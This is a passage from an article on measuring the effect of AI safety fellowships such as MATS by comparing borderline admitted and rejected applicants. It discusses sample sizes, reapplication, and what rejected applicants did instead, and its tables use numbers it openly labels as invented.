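In summer 2026, MATS scored applications centrally to decide who reached the mentors, and the mentors then ranked the people they wanted, so no single score determined admission. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the mentors, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

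An evaluator could compare the last people to get an offer from each mentor with the first people on that mentor's waiting list. The central score would be a poor cut-off, because the mentors ranked almost nobody whose score had only just got them through to the mentors, so people on both sides of that line had practically no chance of a place.

#### Why one cohort is too small

If about half of each group ends up in safety work, a simple comparison has roughly these margins of error at different group sizes.

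| People in each group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 15 | ±36 points |
| 60 | ±18 points |
| 400 | ±7 points |

A study of a small programme such as LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, could miss even a very large effect. Combining all the offers and waiting-list places from MATS's summer 2026 round would give a margin of error of about 15 points. The regression would need even more people, because it has to estimate the slope as well as the jump. The auditor therefore suggested combining data from several programmes, which would give an average for the group but little information about any one programme. MATS could also combine data from its own rounds.

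#### Applicants who try again

Rejected applicants often reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If a quarter of narrowly rejected applicants got in later and benefited just as much, a 20-point effect would look like 15 points when they were compared with the applicants accepted initially. Others would join a different fellowship. The comparison would then show what one programme adds when similar ones exist, which is useful to its funder but understates the programmes' combined effect.

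The results would also apply only to borderline applicants. An ML4Good organiser said that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three participants in a group of 15, whom the method would never compare with anyone. The auditor, replying to another commenter who raised a similar point, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, but nobody has tested either claim.

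### Recording what the rejected did instead

As the auditor described it, the study would show how many people a programme brought into safety but not where they came from. To learn that, evaluators would also need to record what the near misses did when they weren't working on safety. The numbers in this example are again invented.

| Main activity 18 months after the decision | Just admitted | Just rejected | Difference |
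|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Capabilities research | 5% | 9% | −4 |
| Another field | 20% | 32% | −12 |
| Study, job search or no settled plan | 15% | 19% | −4 |

The programme could truthfully advertise that 60% of these participants went into safety research, but 40% of participants would have done so without it. Of the 20 percentage points it added, 12 came from other fields, four from capabilities research and four from people without a settled career. Such figures would be direct evidence of where these researchers came from, which is useful because their prior work is little guide to that. They would also test the fund managers' worry that people who can't get safety funding join labs instead.

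The smallest numbers would be the hardest to measure. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the capabilities figure would be about 3.5 points, barely small enough to detect a four-point difference. With 60 in each group, it would be about nine points.

Evaluators should check twice, because what people put aside for the training can differ from the career they later give up. A check during the 12-week programme would show what it replaced, and another at 18 months would show which careers people had given up. Public profiles would be enough for many of them but not for staff of AI companies. One MATS alumnus, for example, was about to join an Anthropic safety team as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that capabilities researchers there also hold. Evaluators would have to read such people's papers or ask them.

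They would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis for using scores that programmes collected for admissions. For future rounds, a checkbox on the application form would be enough. Much of the data from past rounds already exists. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 3,516 completed applications for the three rounds from summer 2024 to summer 2025, and about 18 months or more have passed since those admissions decisions.
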